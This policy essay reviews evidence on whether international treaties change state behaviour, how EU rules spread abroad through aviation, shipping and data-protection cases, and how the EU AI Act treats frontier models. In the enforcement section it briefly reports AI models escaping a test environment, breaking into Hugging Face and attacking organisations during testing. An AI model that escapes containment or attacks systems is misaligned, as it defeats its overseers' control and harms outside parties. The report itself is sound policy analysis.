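
### A review of 224 studies

The broadest study is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), which Steven Hoffman led at York University in Toronto. It combines the results of existing research. In an article for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman explained that the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified the effect of a treaty between more than two countries. The team's combined estimates use only the 82 higher-quality studies.

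Because the studies measured things as different as child labour, migration and health, the team converted their results to Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is normally an estimate divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. An estimated 2-percentage-point reduction in child labour with a standard error of 1 has a Z-statistic of 2, and so does a 20-point reduction with a standard error of 10. Z-statistics are therefore better at showing whether treaties have an effect than how large it is.

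Poirier and Hoffman summarise the results for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Only trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects states intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some of these treaties may appear ineffective only because good studies are lacking, so their title overstates the evidence.

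The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including more child labour and worse human rights practices. In York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022), Mathieu Poirier suggests that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them. But nearly every country has joined this convention, so researchers have few non-members for comparison, and it is hard to be confident that the convention itself caused the harm.

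Outside trade and finance, the team also compared treaties with and without four features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules and enforcement (such as fines or expulsion). Of these, only enforcement was associated with better results. But negotiators decide which treaties get enforcement, so those treaties may have worked for other reasons. This weakens Poirier and Hoffman's advice that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

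Treaties also seemed to have less effect when more countries negotiated them, perhaps because large groups weaken the text to reach consensus. Treaties from economic bodies such as the OECD had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies did not. But economic bodies mostly write economic treaties, so the subject may matter more than the number of countries negotiating.

### Why members can look better than outsiders

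Suppose 50 governments care a lot about AI safety and 50 do not. Without a treaty, 45 of the first group and 10 of the second would test AI models before release. A treaty then requires testing, and only the governments that care join it.

| | States | Test without the treaty | Test with the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| **Outsiders** | 50 | 10 | 10 |

If 90% of a treaty's 50 members test their AI models and only 20% of non-members do, a researcher comparing the two groups would find a gap of 70 percentage points, even if the treaty had changed nothing. If the treaty had persuaded three more members to test, the gap would be 76 points, but the treaty would have caused only 6 of them.

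This is called selection bias. Researchers can reduce it by comparing states that are similar in wealth, trade or type of government, but no dataset records how much a government cares. The bias can also make a treaty look worse than it is. A treaty that offers help may attract the states with the worst problems, just as a new drug that works may still have less healthy users if sick people choose to take it and healthy people refuse it. The drug comparison comes from *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005), a study of an International Monetary Fund (IMF) rule.

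Countries that accept this rule, Article VIII of the IMF's treaty, promise not to restrict payments for foreign trade and similar transactions. An earlier study by Beth Simmons had found that signatories were up to 27% less likely to impose restrictions than other countries. Von Stein reanalysed the same data, on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, and found that countries changed their behaviour before they signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before signing. The IMF usually urged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions.

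Von Stein then estimated countries' decisions to sign and their later behaviour together, to allow for unmeasured influences on both, such as a government's commitment to open markets. For signatories, the correlation between the unmeasured reasons for signing and the unmeasured reasons for imposing restrictions was −0.53, on a scale from −1 to 1. This means the countries most inclined to sign were also less inclined to impose restrictions, for reasons missing from the data.

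By this estimate, selection bias accounted for 31% to 95% of the effect that the usual method found. Signing made a country 13% less likely to reimpose restrictions in the first year after lifting them, and made almost no difference after that.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agreed that selection bias was a problem but disputed von Stein's conclusion, arguing that a treaty can attract states that are already willing and still hold them to their promises later. They also objected that von Stein's method makes strong assumptions about how the unmeasured factors are distributed. In a later review of the field, Simmons calls the available remedies for selection "highly imperfect". Even for a fairly simple monetary rule, with three decades of data, experts could not agree on how much the treaty mattered.

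In Hoffman's review, studies found larger effects when they measured a treaty's impact at signing than at ratification or later. Poirier and Hoffman think this may be because negotiating and signing a treaty changes governments' attitudes. Von Stein's results suggest another explanation, since states that change their policies before signing would produce much the same pattern.

A treaty can be useful even if it only selects willing states. Von Stein argues that joining may show financial markets which governments are serious, because reaching the IMF's standard takes effort. Kaplow (2015) similarly argues that a state's memberships in nuclear agreements, taken together, provide information about what it wants. An AI agreement that admitted only countries with a working regulator and a record of testing would give other governments information about its members, even if it didn't change their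 behaviour.

### Keeping easy promises

States also choose what their treaties demand, so high compliance may mean only that a treaty demands little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, illustrate this with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75% has harmed music in her district. She counts the mistakes at 15 concerts there and 15 in a district that made no cuts, finds about the same number and concludes that rehearsals don't help. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces.

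Downs and colleagues use "depth" to mean how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They model two countries that would each charge 100% tariffs without an agreement. If one cheats, the other punishes it by raising tariffs again for a time. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on an agreement to cut tariffs by 5%. Even permanent punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating as the cuts get deeper.

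Several historical cases fit the model. The SALT II arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union lacked strong enforcement, but it demanded little, letting the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s demanded much more, and the United States, Japan and Italy all built ships larger than the treaty allowed or than they had announced. In trade, governments strengthened enforcement as they made deeper cuts to trade barriers. A country that lost a dispute under the old trade agreement, GATT, could block the ruling. Under the World Trade Organization, which replaced it in 1995, a ruling stands unless every member votes to reject it.

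START I and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles fit less well, because they made deep cuts with no provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties. They also suggest that the Montreal Protocol asked for little that states were not already prepared to do. This is truer of its first limits than of the later phase-out.

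High compliance with an AI agreement would therefore be weak evidence of success. Developers that already test their models can easily keep a promise to test them.

### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty limit the spread of nuclear weapons?

The selection problem is especially difficult for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A state that never wanted nuclear weapons would give up little by joining. Another state might want them but join under pressure from its allies, and inspections and the threat of sanctions might then keep it from building them. The treaty would have restrained only the second state, but a dataset would record both as members without nuclear weapons.

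Six of 13 statistical studies found that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes these studies and a later, more careful one from 2016 by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu.

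Fuhrmann and Lupu worked in three steps:

1. They used what they could measure about each country to estimate how likely it was to ratify the NPT in a given year.
2. They paired members with non-members that were similar in this and other respects. The same country could appear several times, because each observation was one country in one year.
3. They compared how often the two groups pursued nuclear weapons.

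A non-member had an estimated 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member. The difference seems fairly robust, since an unmeasured factor would have to be quite strong to reverse it.

A government's wish for nuclear weapons could be that strong, because it would affect both whether the country joined and what it did afterwards, and governments have good reason to hide it. Researchers are also unsure when some nuclear programmes began and ended, and so few countries have built a bomb that reclassifying one or two cases can change the results. CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that anyone can settle the question with statistics.

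Another argument for the treaty is that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to it and its safeguards, as CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out. Selection affects this record too, because India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first nuclear test.

### What treaties usually contain

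Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, took a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection and recorded which clauses they contained. The sample covers economics, the environment, human rights and security, and includes agreements between two states and among three or more. *(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos, 2016) reports most of the figures below, and *Punishment provisions* (Koremenos, 2016) reports the one for punishment in security agreements.

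| Clause | How common it is |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | Just over half of agreements |
| Dispute resolution | About half, but under a third of environmental agreements |
| Formal punishment | Almost half of economic and human rights agreements, but about a sixth of security agreements |
| An end date | Over 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones |
| Withdrawal | 70% of agreements |
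| An escape clause, which lets a state suspend some duties in difficult times | 19% of agreements |

A different dataset gives higher figures for environmental agreements. Université Laval's *Other codings of IEA design features* lists data by Thomas Bernauer and colleagues on 211 agreements, of which 147 provide for monitoring, 120 for dispute settlement and 65 for enforcement. The two datasets probably differ in which agreements they count and how they classify them.

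Punishment clauses are rarest in security agreements, where cheating can be most dangerous. The NPT has none, while the International Coffee Agreements of the 1960s described penalties in great detail. Koremenos (2011) argues that states sometimes leave these clauses out on purpose and punish violators informally. States have imposed sanctions over nuclear programmes, for example. Studies based only on a treaty's text can therefore miss some of its enforcement.

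Koremenos also argues that states choose a treaty's clauses to suit the problem. They would want an outside body to punish cheating where members gain by breaking the rules, but not where they only need a common technical standard. This makes it hard to tell whether a clause works. Enforcement will look less effective than it is if states add it mostly to difficult agreements, and more effective than it is if they accept it only when they already intend to comply.

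### Using these findings for AI

These studies are a good reason not to assume that a signed AI treaty will change much. They are less useful for predicting what a particular treaty would do, partly because it isn't obvious which older treaties AI rules resemble. In trade, a country that breaks its promises can expect others to raise tariffs in return. *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* notes that human rights treaties lack this kind of reciprocity, because a government would gain nothing by responding to another's abuses with abuses of its own citizens. Limits on frontier AI development are closer to trade agreements, since each side could respond to cheating by resuming development, while rules on how governments use AI to monitor their own citizens are closer to human rights treaties.

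Statistical studies also usually give each country the same weight. This works for estimating a treaty's effect on a typical member, but a few countries build nearly all frontier AI. A treaty could improve testing in 100 countries and still fail if the United States or China ignored it. Statistical methods are of little use for predicting how two countries would behave under a treaty that does not yet exist.

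None of these studies covers a technology that changes as fast as AI. Von Stein had 31 years of data on a rule that stayed much the same. Five years into an AI treaty, the models it first covered would be obsolete, and better algorithms might have made its limits much easier to evade. Researchers would struggle to tell whether the treaty had failed or the technology had made its terms outdated. An end date would at least force governments to reconsider the terms, and most economic agreements already have one.

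Governments could also make an AI agreement easier to evaluate. Before negotiations begin, they could record how developers test models and report incidents, because a record started at signature would miss any changes states make in advance. If inspectors could visit only 10 of 40 data centres in the first year, they could choose the 10 by lot and compare them with the other 30. This would show whether inspections changed how the centres operated, without the selection problem that arises when states choose whether to join.

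## When regional laws have changed rules worldwide

Governments can sometimes change rules abroad without negotiating a treaty. A foreign company that wants to sell in a large market has to follow that market's laws there and may find it simplest to follow them everywhere.

### The California and Brussels effects

The political scientist David Vogel called the spread of strict rules from one place to others the "California effect". His main example is car emissions, according to Ma and Woods (2022) in *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S*. Federal law lets California, with federal permission, set stricter limits than the rest of the United States, and other states have been able to adopt California's limits since 1977.

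National limits on car emissions spread too. The United States introduced them in 1970, and Japan and European countries soon followed. Reason's *Regulatory Races* reports that 65 countries, 34 of them developing, had chosen to regulate car emissions by the time Eri Saikawa studied them. In *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, Saikawa contrasts this with the common belief that competition pulls every country down to the weakest standard. Developing countries that export cars to strict markets tend to have stricter limits at home, so trade probably explains part of the spread.

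The effect is narrower than the car example suggests. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, compared what industries in different American states spent on controlling pollution between 1977 and 1994, and found that California had at best a minor influence on other states. A carmaker may want to sell one model in every state, but a factory in Ohio gains nothing by meeting California's rules. California also needs federal permission for its vehicle rules. In 2025, Congress revoked that permission for three of them, and California sued.

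Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, applied the idea to Europe. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU can spread its rules without international institutions or other countries' cooperation. Five conditions have to hold:

- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- Its regulators have the skill and the legal powers to enforce the rules.
- Its politicians want strict rules.
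- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, whereas capital can go elsewhere.
- Companies find it impractical or too expensive to treat different markets differently.

The last condition explains why some EU rules spread and others do not, and why a stricter rule can spread less far than a milder one. Suppose a company sells 10 million devices a year outside the EU. Meeting the EU standard would add €1 to the cost of each, or €10 million in total, while making a separate version for other markets would cost €15 million, so the company will sell the EU version everywhere. If the EU tightens the standard so that it adds €2 per device, selling the EU version everywhere would add €20 million, and the company will make two versions.

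Bradford uses "de facto Brussels effect" for companies applying EU rules worldwide and "de jure Brussels effect" for governments copying those rules into law. Companies can act quickly, but they can also change their minds, and a customer in Kenya cannot ask a Kenyan court to enforce a protection that only EU law requires. A copied law is enforceable, but it may omit important parts of the original. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure effect, because an exporter that already meets the EU standard may want its rivals at home to bear the same cost.

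### How EU data protection law spread

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is the best-known example. Companies need a legal basis for using personal data, and people can ask to see, correct or delete what a company holds about them. The regulation also covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

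Many countries have similar laws, but the GDPR did not cause most of them. The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 76 countries with national data privacy laws in 2011, 120 at the start of 2017 and 172 in early 2025. That is about eight new countries a year before 2017 and six or seven a year since, so the GDPR did not visibly speed up the spread of these laws.

These counts may understate the EU's influence, because they leave out countries that rewrote an old law to resemble the GDPR, and because a 1995 EU directive had already restricted the export of personal data to countries with weak protection. But similar wording does not prove copying, since European and other laws share older sources, such as the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines. China's 2021 law gives people several rights like those in the GDPR but leaves the state with wide access to data.

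The clearest evidence comes from "adequacy" decisions. If the European Commission decides that another country protects personal data about as well as the EU does, companies can send data there without special safeguards. South Korea received a decision in 2021, a year after making its data protection authority independent. Japan received one in 2019 after adding rules for data from Europe. Both changes can be traced to something the EU wanted, though Japan's added rules don't cover data collected from people in Japan.

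Fewer than 20 countries and territories have an adequacy decision, so most countries with data laws adopted them without getting one. The United States has no general federal privacy law, but it has a partial decision that covers companies that join a special scheme. The EU's top court struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, and each time the EU and the United States negotiated a new one. A small economy probably could not get such terms.

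Companies reacted to the GDPR in different ways. Microsoft offered the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide. Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America no longer had a contract with its Irish subsidiary, which put them outside the GDPR. Some American newspapers blocked European readers. Online services can often tell where a user is, so they can divide their markets more easily than a carmaker can.

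Christian Peukert and colleagues tracked more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after (*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, 2022). Websites reduced their connections to outside technology companies, such as advertisers, even where the GDPR did not bind them. This looks like a Brussels effect, but the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data broke two months before the GDPR applied and may also have made websites more careful. Google lost less business than its competitors and gained market share, which was not the aim of the law.

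### Charging foreign airlines for their emissions

The EU met much more resistance when it tried to charge foreign airlines for their carbon emissions. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, industrialised countries were to limit aviation emissions through ICAO, but a decade later ICAO had no scheme for doing so.

In 2008 the EU passed a law to bring aviation into its Emissions Trading System (ETS), which sets a falling cap on total emissions from the industries it covers. Companies must hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and they can buy and sell allowances. From January 2012 the law would cover every flight that landed at or left an EU airport, whatever the airline's nationality. Airlines would get most of their allowances free, but they would need allowances for the whole journey, including, on a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, the fuel burned over Nevada and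 the Atlantic.

US airlines challenged the law in a British court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2011). The Court upheld the law in December 2011. The judges reasoned that an aircraft at an EU airport is under EU jurisdiction, so the EU can set conditions for using the airport, and those conditions can take account of pollution that began elsewhere. They also rejected the argument that the scheme was an illegal fuel tax, because what an airline pays depends on its free allowances and the market price, and an airline with spare allowances could even make a profit.

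The ruling did not answer one of the main foreign objections, that the law broke the Chicago Convention's rule on airspace. The Court applied the general principle that each state controls its own airspace, but it declined to test the law against the Convention itself because the EU is not bound by it. The EU's victory in its own court gave China or India little reason to give way.

More than two dozen countries, including India, Russia and the United States, opposed the EU's carbon charges on airlines, according to Cozens (2012), in *China bans airlines from paying EU carbon charges*. China announced on 6 February 2012 that it had banned its airlines from paying them. Indian officials talked of charging European airlines to cross Indian airspace or cutting their flights, according to Arab News' *China bans airlines from joining EU emissions scheme* (2012). In March, Australian Aviation's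 *China blocks Airbus orders over EU carbon price* (2012) reported Airbus's complaint that China was holding up $12 billion of aircraft orders.

China put pressure on Airbus, which could in turn put pressure on the governments behind the EU's airline emissions charge. Airbus builds its aircraft in Britain, France, Germany and Spain, and its executives met representatives of those four governments on 11 September. VoxEU's *Should EU suspend its airline emissions charge* describes signs after the meeting that European resolve was weakening.

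The US Senate passed a bill against the scheme later that month. On 9 November ICAO began high-level talks on a global measure. Three days later the EU announced a pause in the scheme for flights to and from other continents, and the House of Representatives passed the bill the next day. Environmental Defense Fund's *U.S. House passes superfluous bill to stop airlines from complying* (2012) gives this sequence and describes the vote as unnecessary by then.

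U.S. Congress' *European Union Emissions Trading Scheme Prohibition Act of 2011* (2012) requires the Secretary of Transportation to forbid airlines from taking part in the European scheme if the Secretary finds that this would be in the public interest, after weighing the effects on consumers, airlines, the environment and foreign relations, and holding a public hearing. Despite its name, the law does not itself prohibit airlines from taking part. It also encourages American officials to negotiate a worldwide approach.

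The EU kept charging for emissions from flights within Europe, and foreign airlines paid. Sandbag's *Aviation EU emissions trading scheme* (2013) reports that Cathay Pacific, Japan Airlines and Asiana complied with the scheme for these flights in 2012, although officials in various countries had opposed it. Non-EU airlines produced 11% of the emissions the scheme covered that year. The dispute was therefore mostly about flights between continents, and much less about whether the EU could regulate foreign companies inside Europe.

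### A global rule, but a weaker one

ICAO's members agreed in 2016 on an offset scheme called CORSIA. Airlines do not have to cut their own emissions but instead buy credits from projects elsewhere that are supposed to reduce emissions by the same amount. *EU Aviation between Crisis and Climate Policy* (Brazzola, 2026) compares CORSIA with the EU's scheme.

| | EU scheme | ICAO scheme |
|---|---|---|
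| **What airlines pay for** | Every tonne on covered flights | Only emissions above 85% of the 2019 level |
| **What they buy** | Allowances under a falling cap | Credits from climate projects elsewhere |
| **Price per tonne in 2026** | €66–93 | $10–22 |
| **Coverage** | Flights within Europe | About 60% of international aviation emissions |

The difference in total cost is larger than the difference in price, because airlines need ICAO credits only for emissions above a baseline. Suppose international aviation emits as much as it did in 2019, so that 15% of emissions are above that baseline. An airline that emits 100,000 tonnes would need 15,000 credits, at a cost of $150,000 to $330,000. Under the EU scheme it would need 100,000 allowances, which would cost €6.6 million to €9.3 million if it had to buy them all. Offsetting costs so little that airlines have little reason to burn cleaner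 fuel.

ICAO's scheme will cover more flights once its mandatory phase starts in 2027. But it will still exempt the least developed countries, small island states, landlocked developing countries and some states with little air traffic, according to Ricardo's *The EU's and ICAO's diverging ambitions to reduce aviation's climate impacts* (2024).

The EU probably made ICAO act sooner. Environmental Defense Fund's *Disappointing, short-sighted Senate bill could jeopardize international action on aviation pollution* describes the European law as the only thing that had moved ICAO to act. The group campaigned for action on emissions, but the timing supports its view, since ICAO started its high-level talks in the year the EU's charge took effect, 15 years after the Kyoto Protocol had called for action. ICAO adopted a much cheaper rule than the EU's, however, and the EU gave up charging for long-haul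 flights to get it.

The EU has found that concession hard to reverse. On 17 July 2026 the European Commission proposed to charge for departing flights within 5,000 km of the EU's centre, starting in 2029. The proposal excludes arriving flights, and its range does not reach the United States or China. ICAO objected the same day that the plan "would undermine the only globally harmonized measure" on aviation emissions (Lecca, 2026, *UN rejects EU carbon pricing for flights to Middle East*). Saudi Arabia then opposed the plan at an ICAO conference, with support from Kuwait, Qatar and Egypt (Corry, 2026, *Middle Eastern states oppose EU aviation emissions plan*). Opponents of a stricter European law now mainly argue that it would undermine the global scheme, which EU pressure helped to create.

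European airlines also oppose charging for long-haul flights. In an open letter reported by Euronews (2026), the industry warned that such charges would bring back the retaliation of 2012. FIIA, a Finnish foreign policy institute, had warned years earlier in *The Conflict over Aviation Emissions* that retreating could set a precedent. It thought the opposing governments cared more about power than about the details of the scheme. If so, a better-designed charge would not have satisfied them in 2012.

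### Shipping and the threat from Washington

The EU was more careful with ships than it had been with airlines. It has charged for ships' emissions since 2024, but it counts only half the emissions from a voyage between an EU port and a foreign one, leaving the other half for someone else to regulate. A ship that emits 1,000 tonnes between Shanghai and Rotterdam needs 500 allowances. The EU phased the charge in over three years, and other governments did not respond as they had to the airline charge in 2012.

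A worldwide charge seemed close in April 2025. Members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping body, approved a draft "net-zero framework", with 63 states in favour (The Maritime Executive, *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*, 2025). Ships would have to reduce the emissions from each unit of energy they used, and those that missed their targets would pay into a fund, partly to help developing countries switch to cleaner shipping.

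The framework still needed formal adoption, and the United States tried to block it. Beveridge & Diamond's *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025) describes American threats of trade and port restrictions against countries that supported the framework. In October 2025 Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the talks for a year, and S&P Global reported that the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. A simple majority was enough to postpone the decision, so opponents did not have to defeat the framework itself.

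The framework survived further talks in September 2026 largely intact, according to *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026). But in the first week of December members again failed to adopt it, although most supported it. The IMO's head, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make later work on guidelines and verification harder (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

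Members agreed on an outline for a new text instead, which they will negotiate in April 2027. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes several retreats:

- A single path for reducing emissions replaces two sets of targets at first. It would split in two later, but the outline gives no date and no figures.
- Companies that miss their targets could invest in clean shipping projects, and perhaps earn a return, instead of paying into the fund.
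- The rules would start in 2029 at the earliest, with ships having to comply from 2030.

Even this draft may not pass. The United States rejects any compulsory carbon price and wants a voluntary reward scheme, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026). Tonga attached a statement to the draft objecting that it postponed the main disputes.

Shipowners, by contrast, want a global rule. Their international association said an IMO measure must replace regional carbon charges so that ships do not pay several times for the same emissions, as Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports. A regional law can win industry support for a global rule by making several regional rules more expensive than a common one. But support from the industry and a majority of governments was not enough to overcome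 American opposition.

### A carbon charge at the border

The EU also charges for carbon emitted in making certain imports, including steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser. Importers had to report these emissions from October 2023, and the charge applies to goods imported since January 2026. The EU is phasing in the charge until 2034, as it withdraws free allowances from its own factories.

Other governments have a reason to copy the policy, because the EU deducts any carbon price the producer has paid at home. Suppose making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and an EU allowance costs €80. Once the charge applies in full, an importer will owe €160. If the steelmaker's own country charges €30 per tonne of carbon dioxide, that country collects €60 and the importer owes the EU only €100. If the country has no carbon price, the EU collects the full €160. Nordhaus's proposed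 climate club would impose a tariff on non-members with no such deduction.

Several countries have introduced or extended carbon pricing since the EU proposed its border charge in 2021. The World Bank counted 64 carbon taxes and trading systems that year and 80 in 2025. Turkey is the most convincing case of EU influence. It sends about 40% of its exports to the EU, and in 2025 it passed a climate law that creates an emissions trading system. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium the same year, but it had planned to add more industries before the EU made its proposal. Brazil's 2024 carbon market law also followed years of domestic debate.

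The border charge is too new to measure its effect reliably. Governments may also adopt a low carbon price that keeps some revenue at home without reducing emissions much. Russia has challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization, and India calls it unfair. In a trade deal with the United States in August 2025, the EU promised to look for more flexibility in how it applies the charge. The charge has met some of the same opposition as the one on airlines, even though countries can reduce it by acting at home.

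### Regional treaties that outsiders can join

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, has spread rules by inviting other countries to join its treaties. Nobody has to accept these treaties to sell to Europeans.

The Council of Europe's data protection treaty, Convention 108, dates from 1981. The first country outside Europe to join was Uruguay, in 2013. By 2025 the treaty had 55 parties, but only nine were outside the Council of Europe, including Russia, whose membership of the Council had ended in 2022. A modernised version from 2018 needed 38 ratifications to take effect and still did not have them in 2025. Joining the treaty can improve a country's chances of an EU adequacy decision, because the Commission takes this into account, but it brings few other immediate benefits.

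The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty, opened for signature in 2001 and had about 80 parties in 2025, more than a third of them from outside the Council. Members agree to outlaw the same basic computer crimes, such as hacking and online fraud, and to help one another obtain electronic evidence quickly. This gives countries a practical reason to join, because membership helps their police get records from companies abroad. The United States, Canada and Japan helped to write the treaty and later joined, which made membership more useful to everyone else.

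A treaty open to other countries can still fail to attract the ones that matter most. China, India and Russia have not joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. One complaint was that countries outside the drafting group had to accept rules others had written. They also need the consent of all existing parties to join. European countries had spent two decades recruiting members by the time the UN General Assembly adopted a rival treaty with different rules, promoted by Russia, in December 2024.

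### When other countries hit back

These cases point to four ways for a regional rule to spread, each with a different weakness.

| Route | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Market pull | Microsoft extends GDPR rights worldwide | Companies separate their markets, as Facebook did |
| Copying | South Korea makes its data authority independent | The copy is partial or poorly enforced |
| Pressure for a global deal | ICAO adopts an offset scheme | The deal is weaker and opponents use it against the original law |
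| An open treaty | The Budapest Convention | Major powers stay out or promote a rival |

Backlash depends partly on where the regulated activity takes place. Foreign airlines accepted the EU's charge for flights between European cities, but their governments objected when the charge also covered emissions over the Pacific. The EU has since tried to cover less, counting only half of a ship's voyage and only departing flights within a certain distance. This probably reduces the backlash, though it did not satisfy Saudi Arabia or Qatar.

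The outcome also depends on whether opponents have something to threaten. China could delay orders from a single European manufacturer that four governments wanted to protect, and the United States could threaten to restrict trade with the IMO framework's supporters. The GDPR gave foreign governments no such obvious target, and it spread its costs over many companies, some of which could avoid them by treating Europeans separately. In the transport disputes, opponents could also say they supported action by ICAO or the IMO instead, while making sure those bodies moved slowly.

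An AI rule about how a chatbot treats users in Europe resembles the charge for flights within Europe, while a rule about how a company in California trains its models reaches further, like the charge for a whole transatlantic flight. The training rule could have a greater effect abroad, because a company that trains one model for every market cannot easily follow the rule only for Europeans. The rules most likely to change AI worldwide may therefore also be most likely to provoke the United States or China.

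## Whether regional AI laws are being copied

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the most obvious candidate for a new Brussels effect. Most of it covers particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medical devices. A shorter part covers general-purpose models and affects how companies in California or China develop them.

### What the EU asks of the largest models

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Ten thousand advanced chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach that total in about 29 days. The Commission can also designate smaller models. The company that puts such a model on the market must:

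- test it, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model against theft and attack

Makers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties, mainly to document the model, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, but Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the exemption doesn't cover frontier models.

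Foreign companies have the same duties if they offer a model in the EU. The Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, order changes and impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

The Act contains little detail on how to test a model or when to report an incident. Independent experts supplied that detail in a voluntary Code of Practice in 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to develop and release a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. They must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They must make a first report of a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

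The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. No leading Chinese developer is on the list. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code set Europe "down the wrong path", according to TechInformed. Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration had criticised the Code.

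### The first months of enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent companies the first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

By then the Office already had a difficult case. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post, according to an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

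In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

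The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research. Bloomberg's sources said the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts had questioned this in October. If the experts are right, the EU's law has the same gap that Australia found after the Medicare breach, and any country that copied the law would have it too.

The EU also has few people to check what companies tell it. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In November, several campaign groups and researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. National regulators will enforce much of the rest of the Act, but by March 2026, seven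 months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact.

### What the digital omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act through a law called the digital omnibus. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI inside products such as medical devices and toys will start in August 2028, a year later than planned. The National Law Review notes that the duties for general-purpose models did not change.

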